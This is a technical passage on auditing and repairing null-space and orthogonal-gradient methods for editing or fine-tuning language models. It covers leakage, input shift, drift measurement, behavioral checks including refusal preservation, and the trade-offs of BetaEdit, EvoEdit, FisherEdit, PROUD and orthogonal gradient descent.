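Null-space methods have preserved behaviour in many experiments without meeting the conditions for an exact guarantee, so only measurements can show whether a particular update preserved it. An audit needs a copy of the original weights, the stored inputs, and a set of protected prompts with the original model's answers. The original and updated models must process the same text, because different tokens produce different hidden states even without an update. Running the original model twice shows how much of any difference between the models is noise. When Wu did this, the two runs were identical.

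### Leakage on the stored inputs

The audit first checks each updated matrix separately. Let Δ be the final weights minus the original ones, so it includes anything the optimizer added after the projection. The relative leakage is ‖ΔK0‖/‖WK0‖. A value of 0.01 can mean that every output moved by 1%, or that one output in 10,000 moved by 100% while the rest stayed the same. The audit should therefore also record the largest change for any single input.

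If leakage is high, the part of the weight change outside the permitted directions, Δ(I − P), helps to find the reason. If that part is zero, the cutoff is too loose. If it isn't, something altered the update after the projection, such as Adam's rescaling or weight decay.

Leakage is a useful warning sign when comparing settings of one method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, made 2,000 MEMIT edits to LLaMA-3 8B in one batch and varied λ, the weight on preservation. They measured the average length of Δk at each edited layer and how often the most probable next token stayed the same on questions that the edits should not affect.

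| λ | Leakage at layer 4 | Leakage at layer 8 | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 0.068 | 0.650 | 74.3% |

Fewer top tokens changed when leakage was lower. But even in the first row, 13.5% of the top tokens changed, so low leakage does not show that the model's answers are safe.

The test holds the inputs fixed, as Liu, Liu and Li's leakage measure does, so it misses every change that reaches a layer through its inputs. It also misses changes on tokens outside the stored set and changes to parameters outside the updated matrices, such as biases.

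### Input shift on the protected prompts

The next step is to run the protected prompts, together with the original answers, through both models and record the inputs to every updated matrix. Wu measures the shift as ‖K_after − K_before‖/‖K_before‖, where K_before and K_after hold the inputs from the models before and after the update. At the lowest updated layer, the shift should be exactly zero. If it isn't, something below that layer has changed, such as an embedding or a normalization parameter.

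For a projected update, it also helps to compute Pe, the part of the shift e that lies in the permitted directions, because the update acts only on this part.

The choice of tokens to measure matters in an audit. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 138 fine-tuned chat models with the eight original models they were tuned from. The training data were harmless, but 84 of the fine-tuned models became noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests. For each original model, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of hidden-state entries that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and then applied the same probe to its fine-tuned versions.

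At the last token of the request, the separation stayed between 97% and 113% of its original size in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Measuring only at this token would have missed the change that appeared later. The chat format adds a few more tokens before the answer begins, and at the last of these, the median separation was 38% of the original in models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others.

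The size of a shift in hidden states predicts its effect poorly. In the models with weakened refusals, hidden states at the end of the request moved by a median of 54% of the distance between the average states for harmful and harmless requests, yet the probe still separated the two kinds of request.

An audit can compare the real update with random updates of the same size. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning raised a measure of safety drift by 14.1 points, while two random updates, each as large as the real one in every module, changed it by only +0.3 and −0.3. If an audit finds a similar gap, the update's direction is causing the damage, and making the update slightly smaller may not be enough.

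### The old block on the new inputs

A shift shows that a layer receives different inputs, but not whether its own update makes matters worse. Running the original block on the new inputs separates the two effects, and running the updated block on the old inputs completes the comparison. For example, let a layer have weights (1, 1), an update (0, 5), and a stored input (1, 0) that earlier layers shift to (1, 0.1):

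| Weights | Old input | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Old, (1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 |
| New, (1, 6) | 1 | 1.6 |

The top row shows that the shift alone changes the output by 0.1, and the left column shows that the update alone does not change it. The remaining 0.5 appears only when the update and the shift occur together. The same four-run comparison also works for a whole nonlinear block.

A frozen block's output can also change substantially when its input shifts. In one part of Wu's experiment, Wu froze all the feed-forward blocks. On general mathematics problems, the last block's input shifted by 22% and its output changed by 75%. When Wu trained adapters in the blocks instead, both the adapters and the shifted inputs affected the outputs. Wu had not run the old blocks on the new inputs, so the two effects cannot be separated using the recorded data.

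In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) applied this test to large parts of a model at once by combining the early layers of either a base model or its fine-tuned version with the late layers of either one. For each combination, Zhou measured the logit of the fine-tuned model's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's preferred token. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

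Replacing the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B with those of OpenMath2, a mathematics model, raised the lead by 3.43 logits when the early layers came from the base model and by 3.28 when they came from OpenMath2, so the effect of the late layers hardly depended on the changes in the early layers. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average increase was 0.76 logits with the base model's early layers and 2.44 with the instruction-tuned model's, so most of the late layers' effect depended on changes in the early layers.

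The size of the weight change does not indicate the degree of dependence on early layers. Zhou trained pairs of adapters to give identical answers, one in response to requests in ordinary language and the other in response to made-up codes. The weight changes were about equally large, but the dependence on early layers was greater with the codes, by 5.6 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.2 on Llama-3.1-8B.

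These experiments test newly learned behaviour. An audit would instead measure how far the original answer outscores the alternatives on protected prompts. Models that mix parts of the original and updated models also produce combinations of hidden states that neither model produces on its own, so a bad result may partly reflect the mismatch between those parts.

### Each update alone and all together

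An auditor can measure interactions across the whole network by applying each layer's update alone to a fresh copy of the original model, recording the change in the final logits, and then applying all the updates together. The interaction is the difference between the combined change and the sum of the separate changes.

Comparing logits is better than comparing only answers or accuracy. If the right token leads by 2 logits and each of five updates lowers its lead by 0.5, no single update changes the answer, but all five together put the token 0.5 behind, even though the updates don't interact. Anand's finding that five MEMIT updates were harmless alone and harmful together could be due to small losses adding up like this or to interaction between the updates, and comparing the logits would help to decide which.

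Changes to different layers may well add up instead of cancelling. *Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026) examined the first training step of an image model and found that, in at least 98.6% of cases, the updates of two neighboring blocks moved the output in directions less than 90 degrees apart. A shared training signal tends to produce this alignment.

Five edited layers give only 32 combinations to test, but fine-tuning may change hundreds of matrices. In that case, an auditor can group neighboring layers and restore one group at a time to its original weights. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) did this for five fine-tuned models. Restoring any group between layers 4 and 27 left the score between 53 and 60. Restoring layers 0 to 3 reduced it to between 3 and 22 in four of the five models.

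The paper concludes that the lowest layers matter most for the model's behavior. Restoring those layers may also have reduced performance because the later layers had adapted to the changed early ones and could no longer work with the originals. Restoring a layer can therefore cause new damage, so a drop in performance afterward doesn't prove that the layer's update was harmless.

### Which inputs to use for measuring drift

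An audit should use the prompts that supplied the stored inputs, new prompts of the protected kind, and general text. If only the new prompts fail, the stored inputs probably cover too little. Wu's experiment shows that general text cannot replace either set of prompts.

The 48-layer model that Wu trained on seven tasks in turn was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each task was to inflect words in a different language, such as Northern Sami or Navajo, and had 5,000 training examples. Wu compared three ways of updating the model:

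- **Memory table:** This model has a built-in table of vectors that it looks up by pairs and triples of tokens. Wu trained only the table rows that the current task used and froze everything else.
- **Shared adapter:** Wu trained the same low-rank adapter on all seven tasks.
- **Merged adapters:** Wu trained a new adapter for each task and added it to the weights before the next task.

None of the three used a null-space projector. After every task, Wu measured the model's final hidden states just before the answer. For general mathematics and code, drift is the change in these states from the original model. For a learned task, it is the change from the model that had just learned that task, because comparing with the original model would mix learning with forgetting. The last column gives the rise in loss on the correct answers after the model learned a task.

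| Update | Drift on math | Drift on code | Drift on learned tasks | Rise in loss on learned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 26% | 15% | 39% | 0.31 |
| Shared adapter | 97% | 39% | 38% | 0.30 |
| Merged adapters | 64% | 35% | 30% | 0.16 |

An audit on general text would have ranked the memory table first because it disturbed that text the least. But with the memory table, the model forgot its learned tasks as much as with the shared adapter and nearly twice as much as with merged adapters.

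Drift on general text also accumulated differently across methods. With the memory table, drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first task and then stayed between 21% and 26%, because later updates largely reversed earlier ones. With the shared adapter, it roughly doubled over the seven tasks, with some dips. With merged adapters, it rose from 45% to 76% after five tasks and ended at 64%.

Forgetting was closely related to drift on the learned tasks' own inputs. Across 18 combinations of task and update method, the rank correlation between this drift and the rise in loss was 0.85 (1 would mean identical rankings). It was 0.71 in a second experiment on Llama-3-8B, which had no memory table, so Wu added an empty one. Training this table moved the hidden states by 5% on mathematics and 7% on code, but by 59% on the learned tasks.

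Drift is larger on learned tasks than on general text because learned tasks share table rows with later tasks, and general text rarely uses those rows. At layer 9 of Qwen3.8, seven layers above the table, drift was already 31% on learned tasks, compared with 4% on general mathematics.

The correlations come from one order of tasks and one training run per model, and the 18 combinations include only six different tasks. They don't prove that drift caused the forgetting. Still, the experiment shows that a model can lose specific protected behavior even when its drift on general text is low. Low drift on Wikipedia text would therefore be weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

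The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. CKA, a common score, ignores rotations and uniform scaling of the hidden states, although both can change the output of a frozen final layer. By CKA, merged adapters changed the mathematics states the most, but the direct measure shows that the shared adapter did.

### Repeating the tests during a long run

A single audit at the end cannot show when damage began, and damage can appear suddenly. In Suresh and Hariharan's experiment, LLaMA-3 8B's score on the refusal test XSTest was stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Fine-tuning may need checks after only a few steps. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median separation before the answer had fallen to 50% after 25 of 200 steps. By then, compliance with harmful requests had risen by 9 points, out of an eventual rise of 22.

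Each check should also compare the original projector with one computed from the current inputs. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the principal directions of a layer's inputs change quickly during sequential editing, especially those in which the inputs vary least. An approximate null space consists of these low-variance directions, so a projector can gradually stop matching the inputs it was meant to protect.

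Behavior and hidden states can also change at very different times. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output but could still interpret them in a prompt. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

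A behavioral test would detect the loss of the behavior but miss the later loss of information from the hidden states, because the behavior had already disappeared by then. Measuring only the hidden states would miss the earlier loss. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time until the behavior disappeared, but quadrupled the time until the hidden states lost the information.

### From a shift to a changed answer

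By Wu's margin identity, if the output layer is frozen and the final hidden state (after any normalization) shifts by e, the correct token's lead over a competitor changes from m to m + aᵀe, where a is the correct token's output weight vector minus the competitor's. This holds for shifts of any size. The shortest shift that produces a tie has length m/‖a‖, so a small lead can be harder to reverse than a larger one if its ‖a‖ is small enough.

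For example, let h = (2, 1), and let the output weights be (2, 1) for Paris, (1.8, 0.9) for London and (0, 4) for Rome. The table shows the logits after three shifts of equal length, about 0.36:

| Shift | Paris | London | Rome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Paris |
| (0.3, 0.2) | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | Paris |
| (0.2, −0.3) | 5.1 | 4.6 | 2.8 | Paris |
| (−0.2, 0.3) | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | Rome |

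Each of the three shifts is 16% as long as the hidden state. One leaves Paris's lead over Rome at 1, one increases it to 2.3, and one puts Rome ahead. Paris's initial lead over London is smaller than its lead over Rome, but a shift would need a length of 2.24 to erase it, compared with 0.28 for Rome.

Any shift shorter than 0.28 is therefore safe in this example. An auditor can compute this limit for every token of a protected answer. If every shift is below its limit, including the shift at the token that ends the answer, a model that always picks the most probable token will give the same answer. A shift above the limit may still be harmless, so the auditor should then compute the new logits.

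### Testing the behavior directly

Behavioral tests should compare the two models answer by answer, because the average score can stay the same while many answers change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 test results for compressed models. In 145 of them, accuracy was exactly the same as before compression. In the most extreme of these cases, 17.17% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right.

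The usual specificity scores for fact editing have a similar weakness. In the comparison by Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered the usual CounterFact score only from 89.3% to 87.2%, but the most probable next token stayed the same on 71.2% of the questions. On ZsRE, the usual score rose from 38.6% to 45.3%, while the most probable next token stayed the same on 32.6%. Some of these changes may be only stylistic, because the edits may teach the model to start with the answer itself. Checking this requires reading a sample of the changed answers.

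A finer measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all next-token probabilities. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared it with the share of top tokens that changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered models. The two were nearly equal, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.04 would mean roughly 4% of the top tokens had changed. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models, whose changes are less like random noise, so an audit should also count the changed tokens.

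The number of changed tokens does not show how harmful the changes are. Felicio compressed Gemma-3-4B with two methods that changed nearly the same share of top tokens on GSM8K, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

The audit must also let the model write freely. Many tests supply the correct earlier tokens at each step, a practice called teacher forcing, which prevents one mistake from causing the next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested scored worse without teacher forcing. In Wu's experiment, the shared adapter lowered the loss on correct mathematics solutions, but accuracy on solutions the model wrote itself fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Many of the new failures were answers that the scoring program could not read, so the adapter may have damaged formatting more than mathematical ability.

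The direct test of safety is to have the model answer new harmful requests and judge its full responses. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look safe. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also tests the mechanism by finding the direction that separates two classes of prompts in the hidden states, removing it, and measuring how far the refusal rate falls. A large fall means that refusals still depend on that direction, but only the direct test can show whether the model refuses often enough.

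Behavioral tests can miss rare failures, and they do not show how close an unchanged answer came to changing. Combining them with the internal measurements helps to find the cause of a failure:

| Leakage on stored inputs | Final shift on protected prompts | Protected answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Changed | The prompts contain inputs that nobody stored, or an unconstrained parameter changed |
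| High | High | Changed | The approximate null space is too loose, or the optimizer altered the update |
| High | Low | Unchanged | The leaks cancelled, or later layers removed them |
| Low or high | High | Unchanged | The shift misses the directions that decide these answers, or their leads are large |
| Low | Low | Changed | The original answers had very small leads, or the audit measured the wrong tokens |

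Numerical precision can also produce the last pattern. Felicio found that, with the 16-bit numbers many models use, the two leading tokens tied exactly in a median of 1.2% of steps. A tiny change can alter which tied token is chosen, so an auditor should compute the final logits with 32-bit numbers before attributing the pattern to the update.

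## Repairs and what each leaves unprotected

Each repair for null-space updates addresses some failures and leaves others in place, so the right choice depends on which failures an audit has found. BetaEdit, EvoEdit and FisherEdit limit leakage and interference between edits. Freezing everything below the updated layer, or writing new knowledge to a separate memory, limits input shift. Orthogonal gradient descent constrains the network's output directly, so it accounts for several layers at once.

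### BetaEdit

In BetaEdit, Liu, Liu and Li restore the penalty on the stored inputs that AlphaEdit dropped. Their update is

RK1ᵀP((K1K1ᵀ + KpKpᵀ + λK0K0ᵀ)P + βI)⁻¹

with β = 10. The term λK0K0ᵀ is missing from AlphaEdit's formula. It makes an update costlier along permitted directions that the stored inputs still use a little.

In the earlier two-direction comparison with MEMIT, AlphaEdit achieved 91% of the intended change but leaked 0.027 times that change per stored input. Adding the penalty with λ = 3,000, while keeping β at 1, reduced the leak to 0.0045 but also reduced the achieved change to 56%. In a run of 5,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 8B, editing failed when λ was 0 or 10. When λ was 10,000, specificity was high but fewer edits took effect.

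BetaEdit also protects earlier edits more strictly. It adds their keys to the matrix that determines the projector and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits. Each recomputation requires a new eigendecomposition for each layer but no new pass over the Wikipedia text, because K0K0ᵀ stays the same.

The table shows efficacy, the percentage of edits that make the new answer the most probable one, after 10,000 edits made one at a time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both include the history term here.

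| Model | Facts | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | ZsRE | 93.2 | 0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | ZsRE | 90.0 | 0 | 92.1 |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-J | ZsRE | 0 | 88.3 | 92.5 |

BetaEdit is the only one of the three that works in all six cases, but the contribution of each of its two changes is less clear. On ZsRE with LLaMA-3, removing either change reduced efficacy to zero after 5,000 edits, yet AlphaEdit, which has neither, scored 84.2%.

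The edited models also lost many unrelated facts. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 21.8% to 10.2% in LLaMA-3 and from 14.0% to 3.8% in Qwen3. These figures are low even before editing because the right answer must be the most probable one to count. LLaMA-3's score on the MMLU exam questions hardly showed this loss, going from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000.

BetaEdit limits new leakage but does not undo leakage from earlier edits. Liu, Liu and Li write the penalty as λ‖(W + ΔP)K0 − V0‖², which compares the layer's outputs with the original ones, V0. Minimizing it exactly would add a correction, λ(V0 − WK0)K0ᵀP, to the term RK1ᵀP in the formula. They omit it because they assume WK0 = V0, which is no longer exactly true after the first edit.

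Input shift also remains, because K0 always comes from the original model. Each refresh can remove up to 1,000 of the 14,336 input directions in an edited layer of LLaMA-3, so 15 refreshes could leave none for further edits. Efficacy on CounterFact fell from 89.0% to 73.2% between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, which may be an early sign of this, although efficacy on ZsRE fell by less than a point.

### EvoEdit's claim of invariance

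*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) updates the projector after every edit. It starts with AlphaEdit's projector P. After an edit with keys K1, it computes PK1, the part of the new keys that lies in the permitted directions, and removes the main directions of that part from P. Later edits then barely affect the outputs for K1, so the method needs no separate penalty for earlier edits.

The paper states that the method guarantees unchanged outputs on preserved knowledge, even after thousands of edits. Its first theorem supports this for one matrix, provided that the method never discards small components. But if it keeps them all, a large sample of stored inputs would usually leave no direction free for even the first edit.

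A second theorem covers the practical version, which does use a cutoff. It bounds the distance between the actual projector and the ideal one by a sum of errors from all the edits so far, capped at 1. Two projectors never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the sum reaches 1. The resulting bound on interference also covers only the keys of earlier edits. It doesn't include the leakage on the original stored inputs that AlphaEdit's cutoff allows, or the shift that edits in lower layers cause.

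EvoEdit protected earlier edits well in experiments. Lyu and colleagues retested the first 100 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 8B after 2,000 edits. Accuracy on them had fallen by 53% with AlphaEdit and 2% with EvoEdit. On reworded prompts, it had fallen by 34% with AlphaEdit and 7% with EvoEdit.

EvoEdit's improvement over AlphaEdit was much smaller for unrelated facts, and outputs on unrelated prompts still changed. After 2,000 edits, specificity was 70.0% with EvoEdit and 67.9% with AlphaEdit, compared with 89.5% before editing in the original AlphaEdit experiments. On Qwen2.5, both methods scored about 82.7%.

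EvoEdit runs faster than AlphaEdit because it solves a system whose size depends on the number of new facts instead of the width of the layer. EvoEdit took 662 seconds to compute 500 updates to LLaMA-3 one at a time, including the changes to the projector, while AlphaEdit took 1,314 seconds.

Like other methods that extend the projector, EvoEdit leaves less room for later edits each time it makes one. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out that such methods perform worst when the inputs of different tasks overlap, and that they prevent new training from improving performance on old tasks.

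### FisherEdit

In FisherEdit, Yang and colleagues replace the projector with a penalty based on each weight's importance. Before editing, FisherEdit runs 1,000 MMLU questions through the model and averages the squared gradient of the loss for each weight it may edit. This average, the weight's Fisher information, is large if a small change to the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions. The penalty is the sum of the squared weight changes, each multiplied by that weight's Fisher information.

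A projector built from K0 does not account for how later layers transform a change in the layer's output. Fisher information does, because the gradient passes through those layers. For small updates, the full Fisher matrix approximates how far the model's predicted probabilities will move. This matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store, so FisherEdit keeps only the diagonal and treats each weight separately.

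A diagonal penalty treats each weight separately, so it misses effects that depend on several weights. A network with two layers of one weight each returns w1 × w2 × x. If both weights and the input are 1, the output is 1. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes the output to 1.21, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it only to 0.99. The penalty is the same for both updates.

The evidence that FisherEdit preserves more than AlphaEdit is mixed. In a single run of about 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3, specificity was 75.7% with FisherEdit and 73.3% with AlphaEdit, but over three random orders of the edits, the averages were 73.9% and 73.8%. The reliable gain was in generalization, which was 92.7% with FisherEdit and 90.2% with AlphaEdit. FisherEdit also maintained the model's scores on programming and difficult science questions, while AlphaEdit noticeably lowered them.

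The savings in preparation time are much clearer. Computing the Fisher information took 17.7 minutes, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's projector. Each batch of 100 edits then took about 9% longer.

Input shift remains a problem for FisherEdit. Yang and colleagues measured how far Olmo-3's hidden states moved on prompts similar to the edited ones. At layer 4, the first edited layer, the states moved clearly less than with AlphaEdit, but at layer 8 the difference was smaller. They attribute this to the changes layer 8 receives from the edited layers below it. The experiments stop at 1,000 edits, well before AlphaEdit usually fails, so they don't show whether FisherEdit can handle more edits than AlphaEdit before failing.

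### Training one layer whose inputs stay fixed

PROUD, the method in *Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, avoids input shift by training only the last linear layer between an image encoder and a language model. Its records of that layer's inputs from earlier tasks therefore never go out of date. Prompts without an image don't pass through this layer, so the model's outputs on them stay exactly the same.

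PROUD does not require a null space. It averages hhᵀ over the recorded inputs h from earlier tasks, adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, and calls the result M. The update has the form BUᵀ, where U contains 128 input directions scaled so that UᵀMU = I. This gives

‖B‖² = the average squared change in the outputs on earlier inputs + a small penalty on the size of the update

A simple penalty on B therefore limits the change that matters. At the start of each task, PROUD chooses the directions with the largest predicted improvement on the new task for a given change on the old ones.

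The table compares choices of directions over six image tasks. The first four rows use the same penalty. Accuracy is the final average in percent, and forgetting is the average drop on earlier tasks in percentage points.

| Directions the update may use | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| The 128 that earlier inputs use least | 61.0 | 1.7 |
| 128 random ones | 65.4 | 7.3 |
| The 128 with the largest gradients on the new task | 67.9 | 4.0 |
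| PROUD's choice | 72.5 | 0.9 |
| All, without a penalty | 57.5 | 24.8 |

The directions in the first row are the closest to a null space. Updates along them caused little forgetting but also little learning. This test is narrow, though, because null-space methods normally permit updates in many more than 128 directions.

PROUD trains only 0.52 million weights and adds nothing to the model's running time, but its penalty does not guarantee protection. In a series of eight tasks, accuracy on ImageNet was still 86.5% after the sixth task but fell to 66.5% by the end. A stronger penalty during the seventh task raised the final accuracy to 77.5%.

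The frozen language model can also magnify whatever change remains. The paper bounds the rise in loss on old tasks by a constant times the change in the layer's outputs, but this assumes that the language model's sensitivity has a known limit. In another experiment, training the first connecting layer instead of the last lowered final accuracy by 5.7 points, even though its inputs were just as fixed. The paper's explanation is that a nonlinear function and a second matrix follow the first layer, so limiting the change in that layer's outputs no longer limits the change in what the language model receives.

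### Writing to a separate memory

A memory can hold new knowledge outside the original weights and return it only for matching inputs. If a prompt retrieves no changed entry, every computation in the model is the same as before. The whole-network guarantee then holds exactly for that prompt, whether or not that prompt was stored.

The difficulty is deciding which prompts should retrieve an entry. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on LLaMA-3, GRACE, which keeps new facts in a codebook, had the highest specificity (78.1%), but only 21.8% of its edits took effect. With WISE, which uses a side memory, 43.6% of edits took effect and specificity was 61.6%. GRACE's specificity may be high partly because it changed so little.

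Prompts that share rows in a memory table can still interfere with one another. In Wu's experiment, writing to the table limited drift on general text, but it did not limit forgetting of learned tasks that shared rows with later ones.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, constrain the network's output instead of the output of each layer. For an old example x, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights w together. If training changes the weights by d, the output becomes

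f(x; w + d) = f(x; w) + gᵀd + a remainder that depends on higher powers of d

The method stores g, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, for a sample of old examples and removes from each training step the part that lies along these gradients. The resulting step d satisfies gᵀd = 0, so the output on those examples does not change to first order. Higher-order terms remain, so the protection is exact only for infinitely small steps.

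In the network with two weights of 1, the gradient is (1, 1), so the method permits changes of the form (t, −t). The output becomes (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². The effects of the two layers cancel to first order, but a layerwise constraint would rule out these changes because it allows no change to either weight. The remaining error, −t², is the product of the two weight changes. It arises because the second layer's update acts on the input shift caused by the first layer's update, which is the same interaction that breaks layerwise guarantees.

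The output gradient is a better choice than the loss gradient, because once the network fits an old example well, the loss gradient is close to zero and no longer shows which changes would affect the output.

Farajtabar and colleagues tested the method on five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for training on all the tasks together. They also found that the method worked less well with large learning rates, as expected from the remainder.

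Storage is the main practical obstacle, and Peng and colleagues call it prohibitive for deep networks. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task. For a model with eight billion weights, 200 gradients at two bytes per weight would take 3.2 terabytes. Storing gradients for only the five matrices that AlphaEdit changes in LLaMA-3 would reduce this to about 117 gigabytes.

Storing only the gradient for the correct class of each example saves space, but it leaves the other classes' scores unprotected. Those scores can rise and change the model's answer even if the correct class's score stays the same.

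Making gradients orthogonal at only one layer takes less computation but gives weaker protection. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces* (2020) assigns each task its own subspace at the second-to-last layer, so gradients from different tasks are orthogonal there. The gradients become less orthogonal as they pass back to earlier layers, so the tasks interfere again, especially in deep networks.

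### When the gradients change

The theory behind orthogonal gradient descent assumes that the stored gradients stay correct during training. In an infinitely wide network with suitable initial weights, the neural tangent kernel (the dot product of the gradients for two inputs) stays constant. The output is then a linear function of the weights, so the remainder vanishes. The whole network behaves like one linear layer whose input is the gradient g, and the one-line proof for a linear layer applies.

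*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that, under this assumption, the network's output on every stored example stays the same through any number of later tasks. Protecting all the old training data would need unlimited memory.

If the kernel changes, a step perpendicular to the old gradients may no longer be perpendicular to the current ones. In the two-weight network, ten steps of (0.1, −0.1) lead to the weights (2, 0), so the output falls from 1 to 0 even though every step satisfies the original constraint. Smaller steps in the same direction would eventually reach the same point. Recomputing the gradient before each step and changing the weights by +10% and −10% multiplies the output by 0.99 each time, so it is 0.90 after ten steps.

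Bennani and colleagues tested this remedy with OGD+, which keeps some old examples and computes new gradients for them after each task. The table shows average forgetting in percentage points and the number of trained weights per example in an average task. More trained weights per example should make the kernel more stable.

| Image tasks | Weights per example | Original gradients | New gradients added |
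|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients helped a lot on both digit tasks but not on the other two. The paper attributes this to the kernel changing less on those two. That may explain why recomputing made no difference there, but it doesn't explain why the networks still forgot so much. Limited storage is a likely reason, since the theorem protects only the stored examples.

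Real networks may be far from having a constant kernel. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) measured how much the gradients change when the weights move by the distance the theory specifies. Every network tested exceeded the theory's limit at every width, including a two-layer network with widths of up to ten million. In a WideResNet, a practical image classifier, the change was many orders of magnitude too large, and more training data made it worse. The assumption behind the no-forgetting proof therefore needs checking in each case, although these results do not show how much a network will forget, because the limit comes from a theory of fast training.

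### Recomputing a projector on a shifted model

A new projector or gradient protects what the model does now, including any error that earlier updates caused. In the two-weight network, new gradients slowed the output's decline but did not return it from 0.90 to 1.

To restore the original behavior, an editor must keep the original outputs V0 as targets and reduce ‖(W′ + Δ)K′ − V0‖², where W′ is the layer's current weight matrix and K′ holds its current inputs on the stored text. In the earlier example, a shift from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) raised the output of the readout (1, 1) to 1.1, and a new projector would have kept it at 1.1. The smallest correction changes the readout to about (0.901, 0.990), which restores the output to 1.

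This correction lies along (1, 0.1), the direction the new projector removes. The editor therefore has to correct the output first and apply the projector afterwards, because projecting the correction too would leave it with no effect.

In a transformer, restoring the output of one matrix may not be enough, because the residual connection adds that output to a hidden state that has also shifted. Matching the network's original final outputs is safer, because they depend on every layer and on attention. This requires storing the prompts and their original output probabilities, and running extra training steps. It still protects other prompts only to the extent that they resemble the stored ones.

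BetaEdit's refresh does not do this, because it never runs the stored text through the edited model. Yang and colleagues tried a different refresh, updating FisherEdit's importance scores after every 100 edits. Specificity fell from 75.7% to about 75%, and each batch took about 95 seconds longer. They computed the new scores on the facts they had just edited, so the scores could not measure which weights mattered for the original behavior.

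### Matching repairs to failures

Several failures can occur together, in which case one repair may reveal the next problem instead of solving the whole of it.

| Failure | Sign | Repair | Still unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approximate null space leaks | Outputs on stored inputs change, although the update stays in the permitted directions | Lower the cutoff or restore the penalty, as in BetaEdit | Earlier leakage and shifted inputs |
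| The optimizer alters the projected update | Part of the weight change lies outside the permitted directions | Project the change that the weights actually receive | Everything the projector does not cover |
| New edits overwrite earlier ones | Early edits fail when tested again | Add earlier keys to the projector, as in BetaEdit and EvoEdit | Room for new edits shrinks |
| Updates keep growing | The size of the weights rises steadily | Penalize update size, or rescale the targets | Inputs that nobody stored |
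| Lower layers shift the inputs | Inputs on protected prompts differ above the lowest updated layer | Train one layer with everything before it frozen, or use a separate memory | Changes that later layers magnify, and prompts that share memory entries |
| Updates are harmful only in combination | The joint change in the logits differs from the sum of the separate changes | Constrain the final outputs, for example with orthogonal gradient descent | Large steps and unstored examples |
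| The projector or stored gradients are out of date | New ones computed on the same text differ from the old ones | Correct the outputs toward the original ones, then recompute | Prompts without recorded outputs |
| Attention brings in changes from edited tokens | Answers change when the prompt mentions the edited subject | Constrain attention scores and values, or penalize extra attention to the subject | Tokens that the edit must change |
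| The stored inputs cover too little | Stored prompts pass and new ones of the same kind fail | Store more varied inputs, including the tokens of the answers | Less room remains for learning |
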